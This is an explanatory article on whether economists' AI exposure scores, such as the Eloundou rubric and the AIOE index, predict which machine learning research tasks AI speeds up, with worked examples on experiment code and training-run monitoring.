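# Do labor-economics exposure scores predict which machine learning research tasks AI speeds up?

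## What an exposure score measures

An exposure score is a labor economist's rating of how much artificial intelligence could help with a task or a whole job, whether by replacing the worker or only assisting. It is not a forecast of adoption or job loss. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou and colleagues, which rates tasks one at a time. The AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) of Felten, Raj and Seamans, also widely used, starts from the abilities an occupation uses. Economists built both to compare occupations across a national economy, but the same kind of rating can also compare the parts of a single line of work. People who forecast AI are particularly interested in machine learning research, the work of designing, training and testing AI models.

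### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Exposure scores rest on economists' task approach, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks and holds that a new technology changes the job by changing who or what does each task. *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise* (Autor, 2024) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's expertise in performing tasks. For example, writing a script that loads training data is a task, and knowing the programming language is a skill. Employers give each task to the worker or machine with a comparative advantage in it, so a machine can take over a task that people do well if their time is worth more elsewhere.

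In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) used the approach to explain how computers had changed work. They argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules and complement them in nonroutine problem-solving and complex communication. Their model could explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand toward college-educated labor in the United States between 1970 and 1998. They attributed almost half of that effect to changes in tasks within occupations whose names had stayed the same, which job titles alone would not show.

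The 2003 line between routine and nonroutine tasks doesn't hold for language models. Writing code for a new experiment is nonroutine problem-solving on any ordinary reading, which would put it among the tasks computers only assist with, but language models now write such code. Exposure scores are in effect an attempt to redraw the line for language models, task by task.

### From task scores to job scores

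Most economists take the tasks they rate from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It covers more than 900 occupations and contains roughly 20,000 task statements, each describing one piece of work, along with the knowledge, skills and abilities each occupation requires. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used O\*NET data in some way.

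The usual procedure has two steps. Raters, who may be people or a language model, read each task statement and give it a label, such as "no exposure". The economist then turns the labels into numbers and averages them over the occupation:

$$E_{\text{job}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the score of task $i$, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is its weight, which may be equal for all tasks or larger for those that matter more to the job. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, six of them fully exposed and four not at all, scores 0.6. Indexes that start from abilities average over abilities instead. A few studies rate the whole occupation directly, as Frey and Osborne did in 2017. Putka and colleagues also separate measures based on AI's capabilities from measures based on usage, in which researchers match records of real conversations with AI to the O\*NET tasks people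 were doing.

Exposure scores depend heavily on what the rater counts as AI. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 1.8% of jobs could have more than half their tasks affected by language models with simple interfaces. For the same jobs and tasks, the share rose to just over 46% when they also counted software that people had built or would probably build around the models.

Averaging also discards information. Two occupations can both score 0.6 with entirely different tasks, and a single score for "AI researcher" can't show whether AI will help more with debugging or with choosing what to study. The individual task ratings are more useful for that. But O\*NET's task statements are a poor starting point because they are very broad. For example, one statement for computer and information research scientists, the closest occupation to an AI researcher, is "Analyze problems to develop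 solutions involving computer hardware and software".

### What machine learning researchers do

Machine learning research runs in a loop. Researchers decide which questions deserve their time and computing power, then design an experiment, for instance to test whether a changed training recipe yields a better model. They write and debug the code, collect or generate the data, and run the experiment. A small experiment may need only a single command, but a large training run spreads over many machines, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that monitoring it takes rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. Afterwards the researchers analyze the results, which suggest further experiments, and report them to colleagues. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research group Epoch AI sorts this work under six headings (decide, design, build, run,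 analyze and communicate) and breaks it into more than sixty tasks. The "run" heading includes some work that outsiders might not consider research, such as keeping computing clusters healthy and serving finished models to users.

### Five quantities that people confuse

Suppose a researcher would take three hours to write the code for a training experiment without AI. There are at least five ways to measure how much AI helps with that task, and they use different units.

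**Exposure** is a judgment about what AI could do. In the Eloundou rubric, a task counts as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. Writing experiment code very probably qualifies, but the rater judges this from a description of the task, without anyone having to write code.

**Use** is how much people turn to AI for the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the output of the company's coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps) by type of research work. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher's total use, measured in output tokens (the word fragments that models produce), was more than 50 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025. Use measures consumption, so an agent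 that struggles with the experiment code for an hour registers more use than one that gets it right on the first attempt. "Observed exposure", which economists build from usage records, is also a measure of use, despite its name.

**Unassisted success** is the share of tasks given to an AI agent that it completes without a person stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That range includes the three-hour coding job but also many other kinds of work, so 46% is not the success rate for experiment code. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Learning to choose tasks that agents are good at would raise the rate even if the agents had not improved, while choosing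 more ambitious tasks would make the rate understate their improvement.

**Speed-up** is the time a task takes without the AI assistance in question, divided by the time it takes with it, at equal quality. It depends on the success rate but also on what people spend on asking, checking and repairing. Let $T$ be the time the researcher would need alone, $c$ the time spent on writing the request and checking the result, and $p$ the agent's success rate. If a failed attempt is worthless and the researcher starts again from nothing, the average speed-up is

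$$S = \frac{T}{c + (1-p)\,T}$$

With $T$ at three hours, $c$ at half an hour and $p$ at 0.46, the speed-up is 1.4x. If a failed attempt still leaves usable code that saves half the work, the speed-up rises to 2.3x at the same success rate. If instead the agent succeeds a quarter of the time, its failures are worthless and checking takes an hour, the speed-up is 0.92x, so the researcher would have been faster alone. The inputs other than the 46% are invented, but the spread is realistic enough to matter. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. A count of unassisted successes excludes these tasks, although many of them presumably saved a good deal of time.

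**The pace of the whole research program** is how quickly it produces better models or new knowledge. If writing experiment code takes up 20% of a team's working time (another invented figure) and AI makes it 2.3 times faster, the team gets through the same work about 1.13 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the gain would stop at 1.25x, because the other 80% would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. OpenAI says that in its own research, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of effort and become the bottleneck, and that computing power is a further constraint. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) raise the same issue for science in general.

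The arithmetic assumes that the team keeps doing the same mix of work, but that mix may change. When code takes less effort to write, researchers can try ideas they would once have dropped. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the agents. More experiments also may not produce proportionally more progress.

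A research activity can therefore score high on one measure and low on another. According to estimates that EconoTimes reported for August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded unassisted at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. If all code-writing received a single exposure rating, serving code would be rated as highly as any other code. Despite the high success rate, monitoring by agents doesn't make a training run finish sooner, though it frees the researcher's attention. High-level planning accounts for a tiny fraction of the agents' output tokens, so it would score low by that measure. But plans are short, and a few sentences of good advice against a doomed experiment could save weeks of computing.

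### Why apply the scores to AI research

The question is of interest because AI that speeds up AI research brings better AI sooner, which may speed up the research further. Forecasters call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) argued that to understand and govern the technology, society would need some idea of when the key advances in automation would come. The order in which tasks speed up also matters. If coding speeds up long before the choice of experiments does, human judgment becomes the bottleneck. If AI accelerates work on capabilities before work on safety, the gap between them widens. Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect this order, since safety is harder to measure.

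Few direct measurements of this exist. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, mostly cover software engineering and leave out much of the rest of research, such as generating and ranking ideas. Chan and colleagues add that nobody knows how directly better benchmark results lead to higher productivity, given the difficulty of fitting AI into real work. Asking researchers how much faster they work is easy but unreliable. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report from the AI company Anthropic and concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier findings that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

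Laboratories have begun to publish more from their internal records. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes Anthropic's September 2026 index, which found that the company's model Claude "leads" about 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. That figure is an automation level, which rates how much of the work AI does and doesn't measure time saved. Claude also did the rating, with one instance investigating how each task gets done and a separate one assigning the level.

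With so little evidence available, forecasters have tended to extend the trends they can measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Epoch AI calls this "streetlighting", after the habit of searching where the light is good. Exposure ratings are an easy way to cover tasks that those trends don't capture. Raters need only a list of tasks and a rubric, not a laboratory's records, and they can score "decide which experiment to run next" as readily as "write the code for it". They can also record their scores before the evidence arrives, so that the scores can be tested against it.

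Exposure scores can be tested on machine learning research by checking whether AI most speeds up the activities they rate highest, and whether the speed-ups are as large as the scores imply. A task that Eloundou and colleagues would call exposed should show a speed-up of at least 2x once people have the right tools, which researchers can test by timing the task. The AIOE is a relative index and implies no particular time saving, so only its order can be tested. Ratings could get the order right but the size wrong, for example if AI sped up coding more than any other activity, but only by 1.2x. Those ratings would still help someone guess where the next bottleneck will form, but they would be a poor basis for forecasting the pace of research. For a team that spends 20% of its time on experiment code, a 2x speed-up in coding raises overall pace by 11%, and a 1.2x speed-up raises it by about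 3%.

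## Rating a research task with the Eloundou rubric

A rater has to know which model, worker and tools to imagine before deciding whether AI could at least halve a task's time at equal quality. The Eloundou rubric specifies all three, and a research task's label often depends on those details.

### The test and the labels

The imagined worker has average expertise, a laptop with the usual software and OpenAI's most powerful language model. In the August 2023 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, that model works only with text, takes in up to 2,000 words of context and knows nothing from the past year unless the worker supplies it. Quality counts as equal if a third party, usually whoever receives the output, wouldn't notice or care that the worker had help. The rater then picks one of four labels:

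- E0 (no exposure): the model can't halve the time, or it makes the output worse. Tasks that need a lot of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations, also go here.
- E1 (direct exposure): a chat interface alone is enough to halve the time. The listed examples include writing and editing code to instructions, summarizing medium-length documents and giving feedback on them.
- E2 (exposure with added software): the model alone may not halve the time, but the rater can easily imagine software built on top of it that would.
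- E3 (exposure through images): the worker also needs a system that can view and create images.

The E0 definition, read literally, also covers every E2 task, because it mentions only what the model can do through a chat interface. In practice, a rater has to rule out E2 and E3 before assigning E0.

The software behind an E2 label doesn't have to exist. The rubric lists some things it might do, such as summarizing documents of more than 2,000 words, fetching current facts from the internet or searching an organization's own data. The worked examples apply the label broadly, and they show that existing technology, slow adoption or a human sign-off isn't enough to make a task E0. Booking a restaurant table is E2 even though booking sites already do the job, because someone could build a model that uses the site. Negotiating a contract is E2 even though many people would have to adopt the new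 tool, and prescribing allergy medication is E2 even though a doctor still makes the final decision.

### From labels to alpha, beta and zeta

Let $N$ be the number of tasks in a job and $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ the numbers labelled E1, E2 and E3. Eloundou and colleagues combine E3 with E2 in all their analyses, which gives three scores:

$$\alpha = \frac{n_1}{N} \qquad \beta = \frac{n_1 + 0.5\,(n_2+n_3)}{N} \qquad \zeta = \frac{n_1+n_2+n_3}{N}$$

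Suppose a job has ten tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2, one is E3 and two are E0. If all tasks count equally, alpha is 0.3, beta is 0.55 and zeta is 0.8. O\*NET marks each task as core or supplemental, and the economists gave core tasks double weight for many of their results. If the core tasks are the three E1 tasks, two of the E2 tasks and one of the E0 tasks, the scores rise to about 0.38, 0.59 and 0.81.

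Alpha is meant as a lower bound on exposure and zeta as an upper bound. Beta, the measure used most in the paper, gives half credit to tasks that need added software, because building and adopting software takes further investment. The half is a convention, not a probability or an estimate of time saved. A job whose tasks are all E2 has a beta of 0.5, and so does a job split evenly between E1 and E0, although people in the second job could save time today while those in the first might have to wait years for the software.

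The scores are even cruder for a single task. An E1 task scores 1 on all three measures, an E0 task scores 0 on all three, and an E2 task scores 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on the measure. Beta can therefore sort research tasks into only three groups, however many tasks there are.

### Rating the writing of experiment code

The researcher in the earlier example needs three hours to write the code for a training experiment. This is solitary work on a computer, so the setting does not make it E0. The E1 list includes writing code according to complex instructions, so E1 is the natural starting point.

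The rater then applies the time test, which requires the researcher to finish within 90 minutes with the model's help, including writing the request, checking the code and fixing it. The model needs perhaps a minute, so the result depends almost entirely on how long the checking takes. One rater might assume the researcher runs the script, sees that training works and moves on after ten minutes. Another might assume the researcher compares every line with the experimental design, which could take more than an hour.

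The quality test makes the rating harder. If the code accidentally lets test examples into the training data, the results will look better than they should, and a colleague who receives them may never notice. Such code passes on a literal reading of the rubric, because the recipient sees no difference. A careful rater would presumably insist that the experiment be valid, but the extra checking reduces the time saved.

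The last step is to check whether everything the model needs fits in its context. A new, self-contained script and its instructions fit easily into 2,000 words, but a change to a laboratory's main training code depends on too many other files to fit. Under the 2023 rubric, that change needs software that searches the codebase, so it is E2. The description "write experiment code" covers both versions of the task, so two careful raters could reasonably label it differently.

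Newer versions of the rubric move this boundary but keep it. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) rewrote the rubric for an AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. Code generation stays under E1, while giving precise answers from an organization's internal codebase is an example of E2. The language models that apply the rubric must also label each task by the part that takes most of the time. One of them rated a software developer's task, modifying existing programs to correct errors and improve performance, as E1 on the grounds that coding and refactoring dominate the work. Today's coding agents strengthen the case for E1 because they have built-in tools for searching and editing the codebase, which counted as added software in 2023.

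### Rating the monitoring of a training run

A large training run can last for weeks. Researchers watch the loss, a running measure of the model's errors, along with the state of the machines. When something goes wrong, they step in, for example by restarting the run from an earlier saved copy.

Under the rubric, AI has to halve the time the researcher spends, not the length of the run. If the run takes three weeks and the researcher spends a total of 20 hours watching it, AI would have to cut those 20 hours to 10.

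A chat interface alone probably can't do this, because the model has only what the researcher pastes in, and a researcher who knows which part of the log to paste has already noticed the problem. The model might still help a lot in finding the cause. A rater could defend E1 if diagnosis took up most of the 20 hours, but researchers usually spend most of that time looking at runs that are fine.

The task is E2 because it is easy to imagine software that passes the logs to a model every few minutes and alerts the researcher when something looks wrong. The 2026 rubric also supports E2, since it lists both long-horizon monitoring and searches of internal logs in that category. The loss values exist as text, although a rater might consider E3 because researchers look at them as a curve on a chart. The choice between E2 and E3 doesn't affect any of the scores.

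There are two reasonable arguments for E0. One is that many teams already have simple alarms that go off when the loss jumps, so a language model may add little. The restaurant example suggests that the original rubric would still give E2. But Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, had their raters count only the time saved beyond existing tools, and by that standard the alarms are a reason to give E0. The other argument is that a researcher who doesn't trust the software will keep checking as often as before, because a missed failure can waste days of computing, and then the software saves no attention.

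The scores that follow from these readings are:

| Activity and reading | Label | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment code, self-contained script | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Experiment code, change to a large codebase | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Monitoring, with software that reads the logs | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Monitoring, only gains beyond existing alarms | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the most natural readings, writing code ranks above monitoring under alpha and beta, and the two tie under zeta. If the rater has a large codebase in mind, they tie under all three. A prediction that AI will speed up coding more than monitoring therefore depends on whether the rater labels coding E1 or E2.

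### How the 2023 study was done

Eloundou and colleagues applied the rubric to the whole US economy. People labelled only some of O\*NET's tasks directly and mainly labelled its 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are more general descriptions that several occupations can share. The researchers then applied those labels to the tasks. They themselves labelled the activities that obviously needed physical work. Contractors who had previously reviewed GPT models' output for OpenAI labelled the rest, which probably included most of the activities that resemble computer research.

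Eloundou et al. also gave a similar rubric to an early version of GPT-4 and had it label each task paired with its occupation. They adjusted the wording of GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to a set of human labels. The agreement between GPT-4 and the human labels is partly a result of this tuning, so it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent raters would be.

| Comparison | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
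|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and GPT-4: same label | 80.8% | 65.6% | 82.1% |
| Humans and GPT-4: correlation | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 with two wordings: same label | 91.1% | 76.0% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4 with two wordings: correlation | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Chance would produce most of the 80.8% agreement on alpha. Humans gave E1 to 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to 14%. Two raters assigning the label at random at those rates would agree on about 75% of tasks, nearly always because neither chose E1. The published figures imply that GPT-4 gave E1 to only about a third of the tasks that humans had labelled E1. Agreement on zeta was 82.1%, well above the roughly 50% expected by chance. The human raters and GPT-4 therefore largely agreed on whether AI could halve the time a task takes, but only weakly on whether it would need extra software to do so, which is the judgment that separates experiment code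 from monitoring.

Agreement was higher for whole occupations, where many of the errors in single labels average out. This helps when comparing occupations, such as lawyers and bricklayers, but not when comparing two tasks within one job.

"GPTs are GPTs" doesn't study the disagreements systematically, but it describes three kinds of task that humans and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating: tasks where several people would have to change their habits, tasks where a rule or norm calls for human judgment, and tasks that an existing technology can already do. Examples in research are, respectively, a planning meeting, the decision to launch an expensive run, and the alarms on a training run.

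The main results use beta. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Language models alone could halve the time needed for about 15% of tasks across the economy, and added software raised that share to between 47% and 56%, depending on whether humans or GPT-4 did the rating. Exposure tended to rise with wages. Mathematicians were among the most exposed occupations, with a zeta of 100% from the human raters and 100% even on alpha from GPT-4.

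### What the skill regression predicts

The study's clearest prediction about research comes from a regression of each occupation's exposure on the skills it requires. O\*NET rates how important each skill is to each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues took ten basic skills, added programming, and rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1. For beta, the coefficient on programming was 0.62, so an occupation where programming had the highest importance would score 0.62 higher than one where it had the lowest, if the two were alike in every other skill. The coefficient was 0.47 for writing, −0.23 for science and −0.20 for critical thinking.

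The signs on these four skills are the same under alpha and zeta, so they don't depend on how much weight added software gets. The coefficient on mathematics does change sign, from −0.13 under alpha to 0.16 under beta, which suggests that the raters thought language models needed other tools to help much with mathematical work.

Applied to machine learning research, the regression predicts that AI will speed up writing code and papers more than choosing questions, designing experiments or interpreting results. This is sensible, and many researchers would have predicted it without a regression, but there are some reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

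The regression compares occupations, not the tasks within an occupation, so a negative coefficient on critical thinking doesn't show that raters gave low labels to the specific tasks that need it. Many of the jobs for which O\*NET rates science as important involve laboratories and fieldwork. Some of the negative coefficient on science may therefore reflect physical work with samples and instruments, which machine learning researchers rarely do.

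The positive coefficients are also partly built into the rubric. Its E1 list consists almost entirely of operations on text and code, so occupations full of writing and programming were bound to score high. Eloundou et al. say they singled out programming from O\*NET's longer list of cross-functional skills because they already knew the models could code. The regression fairly summarizes what the raters believed in 2023, but it adds little independent support for those beliefs.

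The rubric's worked examples also include a task for computer and information research scientists, "Apply theoretical expertise and innovation to create or apply new technology". It is labeled E1 because the model can learn theoretical expertise in training and the principles to adapt will fit into the text the worker supplies. Few task statements seem closer to scientific judgment. A rater who follows this example would label much of the thinking in research E1, the same as coding, while a rater who follows the regression would rate that thinking well below coding. The rubric therefore doesn't give a single prediction about research judgment, and anyone who tests it has to say which prediction they are testing.

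### A yes-or-no threshold

The 50% threshold discards the size of the time saving. If a job has ten tasks of equal length and AI makes each one 1.9 times faster, no task reaches the threshold. The job scores 0 on alpha, beta and zeta, even though it now takes 53% of the time it used to. If AI instead makes five of the tasks exactly twice as fast and does nothing for the other five, the job has an alpha of 0.5 and wrongly ranks above the first, even though it still takes 75% of the original time.

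*GPTs are GPTs* calls the time-saving threshold somewhat arbitrary. The authors chose it because raters could easily interpret it and because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. In their trial labelling, the threshold closely matched whether a model could do the core of the task or nearly all of it. If other raters think the same way, an E1 label for experiment code may mean that the rater judged the model able to write the code and assumed the time saving.

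Henseke and colleagues adapted the rubric for British jobs. They lowered the threshold to a 25% time saving and had a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, assign a probability to each of the four labels. A broad task such as problem-solving could be 40% E1 and 60% E0. The model rated 44 general work tasks in each of 25 occupational groups five times, and the repeated ratings agreed almost perfectly.

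They then varied the model and the wording. Most variants gave an average exposure between 0.35 and 0.43 and ranked jobs much as the main index did, with correlations above 0.88. The only outlier was the original Eloundou rubric, with an average of 0.54 and a correlation of 0.72. It was also somewhat worse at identifying workers who said they used AI. The researchers suggest that its all-or-nothing labels and lack of occupational context may explain the difference. The original rubric's 50% threshold is stricter than their 25% one and should have lowered the average, so something else in the rubric must have raised it. But their version also excluded savings that existing tools already provide, and the comparison can't show which of the changes mattered most.

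The threshold is harder to apply to broad task statements, because raters have to guess how to weigh the easy and hard parts. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) argue in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* that this makes ratings unstable, because different models guess differently. They split O\*NET's 18,796 tasks into 23,850 pairings of a task with one detailed work activity and rated each pairing separately. Monitoring a training run would also be easier to rate if it were split up. Noticing that the loss has jumped is E2 on the reasoning above, explaining a pasted error message is probably E1, and the rating for deciding whether to abandon an expensive run is open to dispute.

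Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga also object that a single exposure score combines three obstacles: how much reasoning a task needs, how much physical work it involves, and whether laws or professional rules restrict it. They rate each on its own scale from 0 to 4. Separating them matters less for machine learning research than for medicine, since nearly all of the work is digital and few rules forbid researchers to use AI. That leaves the reasoning scale, which runs from tasks where the next step is obvious, through procedures, contextual judgment and expert synthesis, to the discovery of new knowledge. It could distinguish between research tasks that get the same Eloundou label, provided that discovery is harder for AI than procedures are.

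### Raters who don't know the job

The 2023 raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good labels would require people who do the work or know it closely. Most raters also didn't know which occupation a detailed work activity belonged to when they labelled it. For example, executing sales or other financial transactions covers both a casino cashier handing over money in person and an online merchant emailing a confirmation. Monitoring computer system performance could mean glancing at an office server or watching a training run for weeks.

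This problem can affect ratings of machine learning research too, even though OpenAI staff helped write the study. Contractors did much of the labelling, and experience in judging a model's answers is different from experience in running experiments. Someone who has never debugged a training run could easily underestimate how long the checking takes and be too quick to rate code as E1. Someone who doesn't know how much of research is routine may make the opposite error and assume that all of it takes deep insight.

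"GPTs are GPTs" also raises a more basic worry. A list of tasks may leave out tacit skills that people need to do a job properly, and some tasks can't start until others have finished. According to the paper, its exposure analysis would be largely invalid if tasks are a poor description of how most work gets done. This caveat applies with some force to research, where the results of one experiment often determine what the next one should be.

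### Raters that answer from prior belief

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that three mid-priced language models can rate the whole O\*NET list for under $100. Such models were trained on more text about most occupations than any human rater has read, but they lack the tacit knowledge that comes from doing the work. When a model sees only a task statement and a rubric, its label reflects the associations between that task and AI that it learned in training. Those associations may be out of date or may come from other people's exposure scores.

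The same task can get different labels each time it is rated. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, rated every O\*NET task without supporting evidence, then changed only the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers. More than 20% of the labels changed. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga gave their models a rubric of about 5,200 words with worked examples and required written reasoning, and found that roughly 10% of classifications varied between runs. They attribute this to genuinely borderline tasks. The two studies used different models and scales, so the lower figure doesn't prove that longer instructions help, though they probably do.

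Consistent labels can still be wrong. The British ratings were almost perfectly repeatable, but a model that misjudges a job will make the same error in all five runs. Averaging the runs removes random variation but not any bias they share.

### How far the scores move

Even with the labels fixed, the result depends heavily on the credit given to E2. In their November 2026 index, Mouchel and colleagues varied that credit from 0 to 1 and counted the US workers in occupations that scored above 0.5. The table gives these counts in millions. The first column of results uses GPT-4's labels from 2023. The second uses labels from seven newer models that were given evidence about each task, and the third reweights those seven models to match records of how people use Anthropic's Claude.

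| Credit for E2 and E3 | 2023 labels | 2026 labels | 2026 labels, fitted to usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (alpha) | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 (beta) | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 (zeta) | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 labels, the count rises more than thirteenfold from the top row to the bottom row. The two counts differ only in how much weight they give to software that nobody has built yet. Mouchel and colleagues consider this weight a normative choice that data can't settle. That seems right for an index used to allocate retraining money. But in a forecast of which research tasks will speed up by a given date, the weight should depend on whether the software will exist by then, which is a factual question, though a difficult one.

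The newer labels move less because the newer models assign E2 less often. GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in E2 or E3, while the seven newer models put 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven also assigned E1 more often than GPT-4 did. This is consistent with AI systems now including some of the added software that raters could only imagine in 2023. But the rubric, the models and the instructions all changed at once, so we can't tell from the study how much of the shift comes from better AI.

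The ranking of occupations is more stable, though it depends on how much credit E2 gets. When E2 gets a credit of 0.5 or more, the 2023 scores and the index fitted to usage rank occupations very similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. When only E1 counts, the correlation falls to 0.54. The 2023 and 2026 raters thus disagree most about what AI can do without further software, as humans and GPT-4 did in the original study.

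### Ratings from retrieved evidence

Mouchel and his coauthors want exposure scores to rest on evidence that other people can inspect. In the method they describe in their May paper, a program searches about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts for passages relevant to each task. The rating model receives the best matches, along with O\*NET survey data on working conditions, such as how often people in the job meet face to face. The model breaks the task into two to five parts and labels each one. It then gives the whole task a label, explains it briefly, and cites the supporting passages by number.

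When the models had this evidence, changing the temperature changed fewer than 1.6% of labels. Five people also compared the labels for 200 tasks on which the two methods disagreed, without seeing the models' explanations. The majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1% of cases and the other label in 24.3%. This result is encouraging but weak, because the five people were authors or members of the research group and their agreement with one another was moderate, at 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drop in variation is also less impressive than it looks, since a model that receives the same passages every time will tend to give the same label even if the passages are misleading.

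The November study separates the effects more carefully by having the seven models rate every task both with and without the extra material. Adding the material lowered the average task score from 0.465 to 0.311 and the number of workers in occupations above 0.5 from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. However, the ranking of tasks hardly improved, and the models were slightly worse at separating physical from non-physical tasks, which was one of the checks. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that the material mainly shifts the level of exposure. They added the passages, the survey data and the instruction to split the task all at once, so nobody can tell from this study whether the retrieved evidence made the difference.

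For research tasks, this suggests that evidence might correct overestimates of how much AI helps but do little to show where it helps most. Neither 0.311 nor 0.465 comes from timing people at work, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth. Mouchel and colleagues state that no outside human raters have validated the labels. They ran some comparisons during development but don't count them as evidence, partly because they had picked cases where their own label was visibly better. Their models are also fairly small and had to judge the abilities of much larger ones, which may have made the ratings too cautious.

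The proposal's most useful feature may be that it makes ratings easy to redo. Economists were still using the 2023 scores in 2026, even though they describe a chatbot that could handle 2,000 words of context. Each run of the new index produces a dated release and re-rates only the tasks whose best evidence has changed. The dates at least make it clear that a rating of experiment code from 2023 and one from late 2026 describe very different systems.

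Raters of machine learning research would need different evidence. The existing collection consists of general news and abstracts about AI and the labor market, which probably contain little about how people watch training runs. Reports from AI laboratories would be far more informative, but they also contain the success rates and usage figures needed to test the scores. A rater who reads that agents already handle most monitoring tasks, and then labels monitoring as exposed, hasn't predicted anything. To keep the test meaningful, the rater would have to use only evidence from before a fixed date and compare the labels only with what happened afterwards.

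## Scores built from abilities, patents and learnability

The Eloundou labels depend on a rater's guess about how much time AI would save on a task. Other economists have tried to score exposure without that guess, by looking at the abilities a job uses, what inventors have patented, or whether a machine could learn the task.

### From abilities to an occupation's score

To build the AIOE, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, started with ten applications of AI whose progress the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit, had tracked since 2010. Four involve language (language modeling, reading comprehension, translation and speech recognition) and three involve images (recognizing them, generating them and answering questions about them). The other three are playing board games such as chess, playing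 real-time video games, and recognizing instrumental music. The economists then had to connect these applications to the 52 abilities in O\*NET, such as deductive reasoning, oral expression and finger dexterity.

They made the connection with a survey of gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The answers gave each pairing of an application with an ability a relatedness score between 0 and 1. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten scores, and an occupation's exposure is a weighted average over its abilities:

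$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} x_{ij} \qquad \text{AIOE}_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j\, L_{jk}\, I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{jk}\, I_{jk}}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the relatedness of application $i$ to ability $j$, $I_{jk}$ is the importance of that ability in occupation $k$, and $L_{jk}$ is the level of the ability that the occupation requires. O\*NET supplies the importance and level ratings, and Felten and his coauthors divide each by the maximum of its scale so that they count equally.

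Suppose a job used only three abilities, with these invented values:

| Ability | Exposure | Importance | Level | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | 6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Deductive reasoning | 5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Finger dexterity | 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

The weighted exposures add up to 6.75 and the weights to 1.31, so the job's score is 6.75 / 1.31 = 5.15. The last step rescales the scores of all 774 occupations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a negative score means below-average exposure.

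Dividing by the total weight moved surgeons from third to 387th in exposure and physicists from fourth to 61st. Surgeons had ranked so high partly because they use so many abilities of every kind.

The survey measured whether an application is related to an ability, not how well AI performs. Felten and colleagues found that respondents with graduate degrees, or with degrees in computer science or engineering, gave consistent answers. They also found that AI skills appeared more often in job postings for high-scoring occupations. Neither check involved timing any work, so neither is much evidence about speed-up.

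### Versions for language models and for each year

After the release of ChatGPT, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) produced a version restricted to language modeling in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*. They multiplied each $x_{ij}$ by a weight of 1 for language modeling and 0 for the other nine applications.

Across all occupations, the new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones, but the top of the list changed a lot. Genetic counselors fell from 1st to 42nd and actuaries from 3rd to 132nd, while telemarketers moved to 1st. Fourteen of the new top 20 were university and college teachers of various subjects, compared with one in the original top 20. Two sets of scores can therefore correlate very highly across the whole economy and still differ a lot in how they rank the high-scoring occupations, which include the jobs closest to machine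 learning research.

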